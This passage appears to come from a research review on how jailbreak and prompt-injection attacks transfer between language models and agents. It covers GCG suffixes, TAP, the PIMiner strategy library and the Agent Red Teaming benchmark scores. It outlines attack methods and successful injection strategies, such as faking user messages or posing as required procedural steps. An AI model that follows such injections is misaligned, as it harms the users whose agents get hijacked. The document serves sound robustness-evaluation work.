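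Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) published the main defense of adversarial collection, *Dynabench*, in the same month as Bowman and Dahl's paper. Dynabench was a web platform that took over Adversarial NLI and ran similar projects on question answering, sentiment and hate speech. They argued that worst-case performance is more interesting than average performance on ordinary examples, because the worst case is what matters when a critical system deals with the public. They conceded that examples can fit the source model too closely, and proposed having people write examples against several different architectures. To keep models from forgetting what they learned in earlier rounds, they recommended testing on every past round and on good ordinary tests as well. They admitted that nobody can include models that don't exist yet ("Obviously, we can't"), but hoped that a varied group of current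 models would be close enough.

These replies are reasonable, but they don't justify ranking models on the collected failures alone. Mixing architectures should spread the penalty over more models, but the test set will still omit skills that all of them have mastered, which only ordinary tests can cover. Cost is another problem. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 per example for two conventional sets, and the price rises as models become harder to fool. Kiela and colleagues hoped the more expensive examples would stay useful for longer.

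Researchers agree more about measuring how often people fool each model while writing the examples. In Adversarial NLI, 18.3% of the sentences people wrote in round 1 fooled the model and passed the human check, compared with 8.1% in round 2. These rates include failed attempts, so they avoid the selection that distorts the finished test set. Bowman and Dahl themselves thought that competitions comparing how hard it is to find valid failures in different systems could be part of a healthy way to evaluate models.

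Dynabench later became a more general service. *Dynatask* (2022) describes outside teams running their own tasks on it. One team had used it to host models and a leaderboard but had not yet collected data there.

### What carries over to agents

The penalty on the source model and its relatives should carry over to tests of agents, because it comes from how people select the examples. Ranking models should also remain difficult when nearly all of them score close to the bottom. The transfer rates for adversarial images are a poorer guide. An attacker who wants an agent to forward an invoice needs one particular action, which is more like making a classifier say "sea lion" than making it say anything except "pug". Attacks on agents may still transfer more often than the low rates for such targeted image attacks suggest, because an injection is often a plain instruction that any capable model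 can read and follow, while the altered pixels mean nothing to a person.

Another difference is that a weak agent can look robust to attacks, as Command R+ did on AgentDojo, whereas classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 did very poorly on ImageNet-A, as one would expect.

Photographs differ from attacks mainly in having a true label and no opponent. A score of 87% on ImageNet-A is a fair indication of how a classifier will do on similar photographs next year, because nobody changes them in response to the classifier. The same score against a fixed set of attacks is less reassuring for an agent, since an attacker can use the other 13% or write new attacks after seeing the defense. The people writing sentences for Adversarial NLI were opponents of this kind during its collection. The round 2 model got 68.7% of the round 1 sentences right, but they still fooled it with about one in twelve of their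 new ones.

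## Universal jailbreak strings and what predicts transfer

The best-known evidence that an attack can move from one language model to another comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023). The researchers added a suffix of short, apparently meaningless text to harmful requests. They found the suffixes using small open models, but some also worked on the commercial chatbots of the day.

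The search needs a model whose internals can be inspected. It scores a suffix by how likely the model is to begin its answer by agreeing to the request. The program uses the model's gradients, which estimate how a change in the input would change that score, to choose possible replacements for each token (a word or piece of a word). It tries a batch of replacements, keeps the best one and repeats this hundreds of times. To make a suffix work on many requests and models, Zou and colleagues combined the scores for 25 harmful requests and up to four open models, all versions of Vicuna and Guanaco. They called the method greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG.

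They then tried the suffixes on 388 other harmful requests.

| Target | No suffix | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Each request gets four tries in the last column and one in the column before it. PaLM 2's answers varied from run to run, so the researchers checked eight answers per suffix, and its 66.0% therefore reflects up to 32 tries per request. For comparison, a suffix optimized on Vicuna-7B alone worked on 98 of 100 new requests to that model.

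Zou and colleagues suspected that the suffixes worked well on GPT models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. They also noticed that more optimization could reduce transfer. In one 500-step run, the success rate on closed models rose during the first half and then began to fall, even though the suffix did not get worse on the models used to optimize it.

These figures are out of date because the companies replaced all five models long ago. The suffixes still matter because researchers have studied them more than any other attack to learn why attacks transfer to one model and not another.

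### Two kinds of safety training

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open models. They used three of the original combinations of source models, made three new suffixes for each, and measured how much a suffix raised the share of harmful answers compared with the bare request. The average increase was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling-7B, but some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B.

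The main difference between these models was their safety training. The developers of Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling had used preference optimization, which trains a model toward answers that people or other models rate higher. Other developers had only fine-tuned their models to imitate example answers, including refusals. Suffixes almost never transferred to the preference-optimized models. They transferred much more often to models that had only been fine-tuned, such as Koala-7B and Saferpaca-7B, although OpenChat-3.5 was an exception.

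An ordinary safety test would not have shown the difference. Averaged over five benchmarks, Saferpaca-7B gave harmful answers to only 2.1% of harmful requests without a jailbreak string, compared with 1.0% for Starling.

Suffixes optimized on preference-optimized models did not transfer reliably either, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. But many of them had little effect to transfer, because they had already failed on the model they were made for. After up to 24 hours of optimization, the suffixes made for Llama 2 13B raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Meade and colleagues consider a 20-point increase on another model quite significant, because most suffixes raised the rate by 50 points or less on the model they were made for.

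They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They put little weight on either result because OpenAI might have blocked the attack in the meantime. They think their findings contradict the belief that such suffixes work everywhere, but not the 2023 results. Their journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), has a milder title and calls the suffixes "not consistently transferable".

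### Strength and similarity

Safety training helps explain which targets resist attacks, but not which attacks will succeed or which models share weaknesses. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for predictors of both. They ran the same 10,329 attacks (313 harmful requests, each in 33 jailbreak versions) on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every attack ten times, for about two million answers in total. A language model judge scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (as harmful and helpful as possible).

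If s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for one attack on one model, then

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10,

success = the largest of s₁, …, s₁₀.

An attack counts as working on the target if its best score there is at least 0.5. An attack that scores 0.9 once and 0 nine times would therefore succeed on a target, but its strength on a source would be only 0.09. Because one lucky hit adds little to an attack's strength, measuring strength this way avoids much of the regression to the mean that affects attacks kept after a single success.

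To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. They recorded each model's internal representation of each prompt, a long list of numbers, about four-fifths of the way through the model's layers. For every prompt they then found the 100 others with the closest representations. With G_A as the set of all such neighbor pairs in model A,

similarity(A, B) = |G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|.

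If the two models share an average of x of each prompt's 100 neighbors, the similarity is x / (200 − x), so a similarity of 0.5 means they share about 67 neighbors per prompt. All the prompts are harmless, so the measure does not depend on how the models refuse harmful ones.

The last step was to test how well an attack's strength on the source model predicted whether it would work on the target. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen attack that failed on the target. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect prediction. Across 380 pairings, AUROC averaged over both directions tended to rise with the similarity between the models. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one, so choosing a target unlike the source does not guarantee that attacks will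 fail. AUROC tracked similarity much more closely among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

AUROC measures how well an attack's strength on the source predicts whether it works on the target, not how many attacks transfer. If only the 1% of attacks that were strongest on the source worked on the target, AUROC would be perfect even though 99% had failed. The result is more useful for deciding which attacks to try first than for estimating how many will work.

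Similar models might also share weaknesses for some other reason, such as similar safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more alike and checked whether transfer increased. They used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the answers of another (the teacher). They trained the students on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To keep the students from forgetting how to refuse, they also trained them on refusals the students had written. The researchers never sent the teacher a harmful request.

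Distilling Gemma-2 27B (the teacher) into Qwen-2.5 14B (the student) raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbors in 100 to 59. After distillation, attacks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher. New GCG suffixes made on the distilled student also transferred better than suffixes made on the original student. Two other model pairs gave the same result.

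The distillation experiment is fairly strong evidence that similarity helps cause transfer, although distillation changes more about a student model than the one layer the researchers measured. Similarity jumped early in training and then leveled off, while transfer followed a somewhat different curve. The experiment also makes the guess about Vicuna and ChatGPT more plausible.

Source exclusion may not be enough for test sets, even when the source models come from different companies. If one company trained its model on another model's answers, the two may share weaknesses, as successive versions of one model can.

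### The overfitting account

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, attribute failed transfer to how attacks are made. To measure how much each part of a request influences a model's reading of it, they had the model complete a sentence about the request's intent, removed parts of the request one at a time, and measured how much the completion changed.

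In Lin and colleagues' worked example, a GCG suffix made on Llama 2 7B had 63% of the influence on that model but only 35% on Llama 2 13B, where the words that revealed the harmful purpose regained much of their influence. The share of a readable attack written by a language model also fell, from 67% to 43%. Swapping the two halves of the GCG suffix cut its share to 40% even on Llama 2 7B. They conclude that the added text works through a delicate interaction among its tokens, which the search has fitted to the source model's parameters.

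The two accounts are mostly compatible. Overfitting can explain why an attack weakens on targets other than its source, and similarity can explain how much of its effect remains on a particular target. They conflict more over whether strengthening an attack on its source should help it transfer. Angell and colleagues found that stronger attacks were more likely to transfer, but in the 2023 run further optimization reduced transfer.

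The difference has two likely reasons. GCG's score measures only how likely a model is to start by agreeing, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean more harmful answers. Also, in their main comparison, Angell and colleagues ran one fixed collection of attacks on every model instead of tuning attacks on each source, so overfitting had little chance to appear. One worked example is weak evidence of overfitting, but together with the 2023 run it makes a reasonable case that heavily optimized strings do overfit.

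### From chatbots to agents

An attacker who wants to hijack an agent usually has to make it call the right tool with the right details, which is harder than getting a chatbot to start agreeing. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026), Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr tried two automated methods on 80 AgentDojo cases. One was GCG, with 15 optimized tokens before the attacker's instruction and 15 after it. The other, tree of attacks with pruning (TAP), used GPT-5 to write readable injections and revise the most promising ones based on the agent's responses.

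On the small open model Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded in about 24% of attempts and TAP in about 45%. GCG strings optimized on Qwen3-4B and another small model, Gemma3-4B, succeeded less than 1% of the time on GPT-5.

The GCG strings were the only attacks that Hofer and colleagues carried over to GPT-5, so their results don't show that attacks developed on weak open models are harmless to stronger ones in general. They ran TAP's search again on GPT-5 itself, where it succeeded in 4.5% of attempts when it tailored each injection to one task and 4.7% when it looked for wording that worked across many tasks. With the second approach, at least one of four independent searches hijacked GPT-5 in 30% of cases.

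They also tested the strings from Qwen3-4B on seven other models, using 20 cases in which the strings had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B.

| Target | Strings made for one task | Strings made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

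The source rates are probably slightly inflated because the researchers chose cases in which the attack had worked. Even so, on Qwen3-32B the strings made for many tasks kept about three-quarters of their source success rate (36.0 versus 47.5), while those made for one task kept only two-fifths. This difference fits the overfitting account, and the sharp drop outside the Qwen family fits the similarity account.

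The failure on GPT-5 is weaker evidence that even the best possible string would fail. All the strings in the table came from one source model, whereas the 2023 suffixes came from up to four. GCG was also a poor attack in this setting. On two of the four AgentDojo workplaces, choosing replacement tokens at random did about as well as, or slightly better than, following the gradients.

TAP used GPT-5-mini to judge which attempts were promising. This judge caught every real success but also marked many failures as successes. Only 52.3% of the attempts it marked as successful had worked on Qwen3-4B, and only 29.4% on GPT-5. AgentDojo's program decided the final scores, so these errors did not inflate them. But they probably led TAP to pursue unpromising attempts, and a better judge might have raised TAP's score of 4.7%.

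The kind of injection that worked also differed between models. Blunt text claiming authority to override the user's task often hijacked Qwen3-4B on the first attempt. Such text mostly failed against GPT-5. Successful attacks on GPT-5 looked like a normal part of the document or a necessary step in the user's task.

### Why injections that worked on GPT-5 transferred so well

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, seem to have found the opposite. They used copies of six popular websites, including Gmail and Amazon, from the existing test environment REAL, and placed injections in text that an ordinary user could edit. They combined 18 tasks with 35 templates to make 630 injections. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the attacker's button or link.

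Of the injections, 13% worked on GPT-5 and 43% on DeepSeek-R1, with four other models in between. Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, ranging from 73.8% on Llama 4 Maverick to 90.0% on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1 worked on the others only 39.1% of the time. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop attacks against the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones.

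The difference between the two directions is pure arithmetic. GPT-5 fell for 80 injections and DeepSeek-R1 for 273, and the reported rates imply that 71 injections worked on both. Dividing 71 by 80 gives a transfer rate of 88.8% from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1, and dividing it by 273 gives 26.0% in the other direction. Whenever researchers run the same attacks once on models A and B, with n_A and n_B successes,

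T(A→B) / T(B→A) = n_B / n_A.

The model with fewer successful attacks against it always looks like the better source of transferable attacks, whatever the reason for its low count. Llama 4 Maverick completed only 22% of ordinary tasks, so its 17% attack success rate may be due more to weakness than to robustness. Yet the injections that succeeded against it transferred 70.4% of the time on average, slightly more often than those that succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.7 (68.9%), which completed 83% of the tasks.

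The same injections worked on several models more often than chance would predict. If the models had failed independently, the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5 would have worked on the others about 28% of the time, a third of the rate that Korgul and colleagues found. Some of the excess comes from the page design. Of the 80 injections, 77 used a button rather than a link, and buttons worked better on every model. If about half of all 630 injections used buttons, a randomly chosen button injection would work on DeepSeek-R1 about 60% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the injections that worked on GPT-5. The 80 successes are also far from independent, since they come from only 18 tasks.

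The advice to attackers goes further than the evidence. Korgul and colleagues wrote these injections from general templates and ran all of them on all six models, without optimizing any on GPT-5. An attack developed by trial and error on GPT-5 might exploit a quirk of that model and transfer much less well.

### What carries over

The two agent studies moved different things from one model to another. It helps to separate four of them:

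- A string is the exact text of an attack, unchanged to the last character.
- A template is fixed wording with gaps for details such as the task or the website.
- A strategy is the idea behind an attack, such as passing off the attacker's action as part of the user's task. The wording is new each time.
- A procedure is a way of searching for attacks, such as GCG or TAP. It can start with no attack at all and produce different ones for each target.

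Hofer and colleagues took strings that GCG had optimized against one small model and tried them on other models, and nearly all of them failed outside that model's family. The TRAP study also tested string transfer, since it used identical text for every model, but its strings came from general templates and needed only a single click to succeed. The direction of transfer also matters, because the 82.5% figure is for attacks moved from GPT-5 to models that were mostly more vulnerable, while the GCG strings were moved from a weak model to GPT-5. In the TRAP study, injections that worked on another model worked on GPT-5 between 26.0% and 56.7% of the time, which is much less than 82.5% but still far more often than the GCG strings did.

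*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of whether strategies transfer. It presents PIMiner, an automated attacker built at Pennsylvania State University that keeps a library of strategy files, each with a general recipe, examples and notes on when the strategy fails. The researchers built the library from attacks on GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and then froze it. For each new case, one language model chooses up to three strategies, and another writes an injection and revises it, with a limit of ten tries.

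PIMiner's success rate varied widely across models that were not used to build the library. In 21 cases from a 2026 public competition, it succeeded in 76.2% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 61.9% against GPT-5.1 and 4.8% against Claude Opus 4.5. In 30 AgentDojo cases, the rates were 86.7%, 53.3% and 3.3%, in the same order. The samples are small. The 61.9% is 13 of 21 cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 79%, and each rate for Opus 4.5 is a single success.

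These percentages are not transfer rates, because PIMiner also learned from the new target. It got feedback on whether each try had worked and carried notes from one case to the next. To measure the memory's contribution, Wang and colleagues removed both the library and the notes, leaving only the history of tries on the current case. On four models outside the training group, the library and notes together raised the average success rate by 19.8% with one attacker model and 17.8% with another. Removing only the library or only the notes also lowered the success rate.

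A cleaner test used the library with a simpler attack program that kept no notes between cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the attacks and GPT-4o-mini as the target, adding the library raised the success rate from 14% to 52%. GPT-4o-mini was not one of the four training models, so the gain is good evidence that the strategies themselves transferred.

Some of the seven strategies PIMiner found were more general than others. Two of them supplied about 80% of the successful examples in the library. One presented the attacker's action as a required step in an official procedure, and its examples came from several models. The other faked a new message from the user, and 18 of its 29 examples came from GPT-5-nano. All eight examples of a third strategy came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a test set built only from attacks on Sonnet 4.5 could contain many examples of a strategy that has never worked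 on another model.

Strategies also seem to need feedback from the target. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), 500 new attacks were written from a catalog of older strategies, with no chance to revise them after a failure. They succeeded 18% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. The targets and tasks differ from PIMiner's, so feedback alone can't be assumed to explain the difference in success rates.

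A procedure is the easiest of the four to move to a new target because it can start afresh on each one, but its results depend heavily on who or what carries it out. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as TAP's attack writer, and looked for wording that worked across many tasks, success fell from 45.2% to 10.7% on Qwen3-4B and from 4.7% to 0.4% on GPT-5. Running the same procedure against two models therefore compares them fairly only if the attack writer is also the same.

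A static test set keeps only attack strings, and when those fail on a new model, the strategies behind them may still work with different wording. PIMiner's near-total failure on Claude Opus 4.5 is better evidence of robustness than a low score on old strings would be, because PIMiner could rewrite its attacks after each failure. But the result covers only one automated attacker with ten tries per case.

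## The Agent Red Teaming benchmark and how its scores fell

Claude Opus 4.5, which PIMiner almost never hijacked, also beat its rivals on the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark when Anthropic released the model in November 2025. Some later Claude models did much better still. But ART is a static test set made from attacks on older models, so a falling score doesn't necessarily mean that agents became safer.

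### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan ran the competition behind ART from March 8 to April 6, 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models from eight companies, including several unreleased models. The agents worked in 44 simulated scenarios, each with its own tools and rules. In one, the agent was a medical clerk whose rules let it open only the current user's records, and participants had to make it reveal someone else's. Participants could use direct or indirect injections. They did not know which model they were attacking, but they got immediate feedback and could revise their attacks.

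The UK AI Security Institute sponsored the competition together with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded both speed and the number of successful attacks, which gave participants a reason to reuse attacks that worked. An automatic judge scored the submissions, and participants could appeal to government experts. Gray Swan (2025) announced the US AI Safety Institute as a co-judge on April 2, four days before the competition ended.

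Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and just over 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Measured per user session, the average success rate was 12.7%, with indirect injections succeeding in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The paper also reports a 100% success rate because participants broke every model in every scenario at least once.

### From 62,000 successes to 4,700 attacks

With 44 scenarios, 22 models and a limit of five attacks for each combination, the organizers could have kept at most 4,840 attacks. They kept 4,700 after filtering with the stricter judge, so nearly every combination must have reached the limit.

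This cap makes the mix of source models much more even, because each model supplied at most 220 attacks, less than 5% of the set, however many successes participants had against it. But five attacks that took thousands of attempts on a robust model count the same as five that worked almost immediately on a weak one.

The even mix is less of a safeguard when the attacker gets many tries. Each scenario has about 107 attacks, of which about five came from any given model in the competition. If each query draws an attack at random, the chance of drawing one found on the target itself is about 5%, but over 100 queries the chance of drawing at least one is about 99%. A model from the competition will therefore almost certainly face at least one attack that has already succeeded against it, whereas none of the attacks were found on a newer model.

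The organizers ran the benchmark on 19 models. With one query per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten queries, the rate was close to 100% for most models. The attacks also worked well on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the competition. This is better evidence of transfer than the scores of models that some of the attacks were developed against. But the competition included earlier models from Google and OpenAI, so these two models were a weaker test of transfer than a model from a company with no models in the competition would have been.

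### Transfer as a proxy for strength

The organizers also took the attacks found on each model and tried them on all the others. Attacks usually worked best on the model they came from. The same attacks tended to work on related models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Attacks found on o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred especially well, while o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were particularly vulnerable to attacks found on other models. Some attacks also worked across tasks. One template with a blank for the harmful request worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

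The paper proposes transferability as a "useful proxy for attack strength" because attacks that beat robust models also tended to beat weaker ones. This proposal is more convincing here than in the TRAP study, because participants in this competition could tailor their attacks to each agent.

They could also reuse an attack that had worked on one agent against another, though. o3 was added late, after people had had weeks to find out what worked, and the paper warns that this may have inflated o3's attack success rate. Some of the attacks recorded against o3 may have been developed on other models. Their success on those models would then be unsurprising, and would be little evidence that o3 is a good source of strong attacks.

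Transfer rates also measure an attack's strength only against the models of spring 2025. An attack transfers well if it exploits a weakness that many models share, and developers have the most reason to fix those weaknesses. A set chosen for high transfer may therefore work very well at first but quickly become less effective. This matters for the scores Anthropic published because Gray Swan chose attacks with particularly high transfer rates for those tests.

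### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

In its system cards, the reports published with new models to describe how they were tested, Anthropic reported Gray Swan's estimates of the chance that at least one attack succeeds in 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The rates for Opus 4.5 appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for two competitors appear in programmer Simon Willison's description of Anthropic's chart. The last two columns show the rates predicted by the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the single-attempt rate and k is the number of attempts.

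| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Formula, 10 attempts | Formula, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 38% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% | 74% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% | 74% | over 99% |

The formula's estimates are too high because 4.7% is an average over scenarios that differ in difficulty. Suppose Opus 4.5 can be hijacked in 63% of scenarios, with a 7.5% chance per attempt, and never in the other 37%. The expected rates are then 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. The same two-group calculation gives a rate about ten percentage points too high for Gemini 3 Pro at ten attempts, so the difficulty of its scenarios probably varied in a more complicated way.

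A good fit does not show that Opus 4.5 was immune in 37% of scenarios, because an attack with a one in 10,000 chance of working would also nearly always fail 100 times in a row. Extra attempts may also have added little because they drew on a limited pool of attacks, some of which were probably similar.

ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* reported that simulated attackers who used 100 "very strong" attacks had a 63% success rate against the model. That 63% is the chance that at least one of the 100 attacks worked. On average about five did, though a reader could reasonably take the article to mean that 63 did.

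### The later scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives Opus 4.5 a rate of 16.5% at 100 attempts, down from an earlier 63.0% for the same model. The test had changed in two ways. Anthropic now reported only indirect injections, whereas the 63.0% probably came from a chart that also included direct injections and jailbreaks. Anthropic and Gray Swan had also found and corrected grading errors.

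The table gives the rates at 100 attempts that Anthropic has published since then. It covers only indirect injections. Extended thinking is a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Model | Without extended thinking | With extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7% | 15.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 6.1% |
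| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.4% | 9.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 4.8% |

On a like-for-like basis, scores fell from 16.5%, not 63.0%, to around 5%. The fall was uneven, since Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7.

Mythos Preview's score is near zero only when the attacker gets a single attempt. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports a single-attempt attack success rate of 0.1% for Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. At 100 attempts, the three rates are dozens of times higher and differ from one another.

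The differences between the newest models are smaller than they look, because this version of the test has only 19 scenarios. If all of them count equally, each can add up to 5.3 percentage points to a model's score. Mythos 5's 4.8% could therefore come entirely from one scenario in which an attacker nearly always succeeds eventually, while Mythos Preview's 6.1% must come from at least two. The gap between the two models is poor evidence that Mythos 5 is more robust.

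### Four explanations of a falling score

A score can fall because the model has become harder to hijack in general, because its developer trained it on similar attacks, because the attacks suit older models, or because the grading changed. Several of these can be true at once.

Changes to the test clearly lowered Opus 4.5's published score, but the two totals don't show how much of the drop came from the grading and how much from leaving out direct attacks. Anthropic's cards don't describe the grading errors. The best evidence would come from running the old and new judges on the same transcripts and publishing the results for each model. A change in grading can't explain differences between models scored by the same judge, unless that judge's errors favored some of them.

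There is good public evidence that the attacks were outdated. In the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes ART's attacks and scenarios as "relatively simple for current systems" because their makers designed them against earlier models. NIST had warned in January 2025, before the competition began, that tests need to adapt because new systems fix known attacks but remain vulnerable to others. To tell whether scores fell because the attacks were old or because the models were more robust, testers need new attacks, preferably ones developed on the new model.

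In Anthropic's browser tests, professional red-teamers developed attacks on Opus 4.6 that hijacked it at least once in 80.4% of 148 web environments. The same attacks succeeded in 55.4% of the environments on Sonnet 4.6, but in only one (0.7%) on Mythos Preview. When red-teamers developed new attacks on Opus 4.7, using a different set of 129 environments, the rate on Mythos Preview rose to 14.0%. The environments had changed too, so the increase isn't due to the new attacks alone. But the model was the same, and the 0.7% had made it look far safer than it was. Since nobody developed either set of attacks on Mythos Preview, 14.0% may also be too low.

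Mythos 5 had the best ART score that Anthropic had seen, but without additional safeguards the newer browser attacks hijacked it in 71 of the 129 environments, compared with 19 for Mythos Preview. ART covers only tool use, so Mythos 5 could really be better than Mythos Preview at resisting attacks there and worse at resisting them in a browser. Even so, someone who used ART to choose between the two models for a web-browsing agent would have chosen the wrong one.

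However, stale attacks can't fully explain the low scores. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro came out in the same month as Opus 4.5 and faced the same ART attacks, which still succeeded against them 87.8% and 92.0% of the time, respectively, at 100 attempts. Unless the grading errors happened to favor Claude, something about Opus 4.5 itself caused the difference.

Training on similar attacks could explain the lower scores, but this is a problem for the test only if the defense overfits to those attacks. ITPro reported that Anthropic had trained Opus 4.5 to defend against common injections. Anthropic also said that, in two cases, early versions of the model left out relevant information as a side effect of its "interventions" against prompt injection.

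Developers could have done such training without the ART attacks, because the competition paper describes several common strategies and gives examples that had worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper appeared in July 2025, after the May 2025 cutoff for the web data used to train Opus 4.6. But Anthropic also trained Opus 4.6 on data from third parties, users who had opted in and its own staff, so the cutoff does not rule out training on similar attacks.

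The relative success of direct and indirect attacks is also consistent with targeted training. In the competition, indirect injections succeeded nearly five times as often per session as direct attacks. On Opus 4.5, however, adding direct attacks and jailbreaks to the indirect ones raised the success rate, and Anthropic reports the same for the other models tested. The comparison is loose because only successful attacks entered the benchmark, which could have removed most of the difference between the two types. Still, it is a reason not to treat a low score for indirect injections as evidence that a model resists every kind of manipulation.

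A useful check would be to leave whole families of attack out of training and see whether the model still resists them. Another is to give the model harmless text that looks like an injection. Opus 4.8 mistook harmless content for injections less often than Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic, but it was also easier to hijack on ART. Some of the older model's resistance may have come from being too suspicious, though this could also be a coincidence. Outsiders can run the harmless-text check on any public model, but to run the first check they would have to know what the developer trained on, which the model cards describe only in general terms. Anthropic says it kept the 129 browser environments out of training, which rules out memorizing those environments but not practice on similar attacks.

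The strongest sign of real robustness is improvement against people or programs that attack the new model directly. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic and Gray Swan held a one-week contest with 12 scenarios, in which experts attacked several models without knowing which was which. Opus 4.8 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, the same order as on ART, so the old attacks apparently still measured a real difference between these three models.

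The order of the two Opus models reversed on the browser attacks developed on Opus 4.7. With extended thinking, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.7 in 78.3% of environments and against Opus 4.8 in 62.8%. Some of this gap may reflect a weakness in browsing, but attacks should also work better on the model they were developed on.

For Mythos Preview, real improvement over Opus 4.6 seems the best explanation for much of the fall. Mythos Preview also did better in a computer-use test against Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. With 200 attempts per scenario, Shade hijacked Mythos Preview in 3 of 14 scenarios and Opus 4.6 in 11. Both models had extended thinking on and no additional safeguards. Attacks written for older models can't easily account for that gap, because Shade could revise its attacks.

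A score of zero on Shade can be misleading, though. An earlier version never hijacked Opus 4.5 on the computer-use test when extended thinking was on. Anthropic reported that a stronger version, which Gray Swan supplied later, succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of scenarios.

### What a private leaderboard prevents

The competition paper proposes a private leaderboard, on which the organizers run hidden attacks and publish only the scores. This keeps the exact attacks out of the web data that developers train on, makes it harder to tune a filter to their wording, and keeps working attacks away from people who would use them. ART is better protected in these ways than AgentDojo, whose attacks anyone can download.

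A developer can train on similar attacks even if the benchmark's attacks are kept secret. Nearly 2,000 people know the attacks they submitted, the paper describes the most common strategies, and a developer can hire its own red-teamers to produce more. Testing a closed model also means sending it the attacks, usually through the developer's service. The developer could store those requests and later train on them, which would defeat the purpose of the secrecy, so the protection depends on the developer's conduct as well as the organizers'.

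Repeated scoring can also make a hidden set less reliable. A developer that tests many versions of a model and releases the one with the best score is selecting partly on luck, even if nobody there sees an attack. With 19 scenarios and success rates of a few percent, luck can have a large effect on which version scores best. Publishing the number of scored versions would let readers judge how serious the problem is, and organizers could limit how often a developer may submit.

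Keeping the attacks private makes other faults harder to find. Outsiders can't count near-duplicates, check the judge or compute source-excluded scores. A model's developer may also be unable to investigate its results. Opus 4.6 was more vulnerable on ART with extended thinking than without it, the reverse of the pattern in earlier Claude models. Anthropic didn't see this effect in its other injection tests, and it couldn't investigate the cause because it couldn't see the scenarios or the model's responses. Organizers could solve much of this without publishing the attacks by letting an independent auditor see them, or by publishing each attack's date, source model and family with its results.

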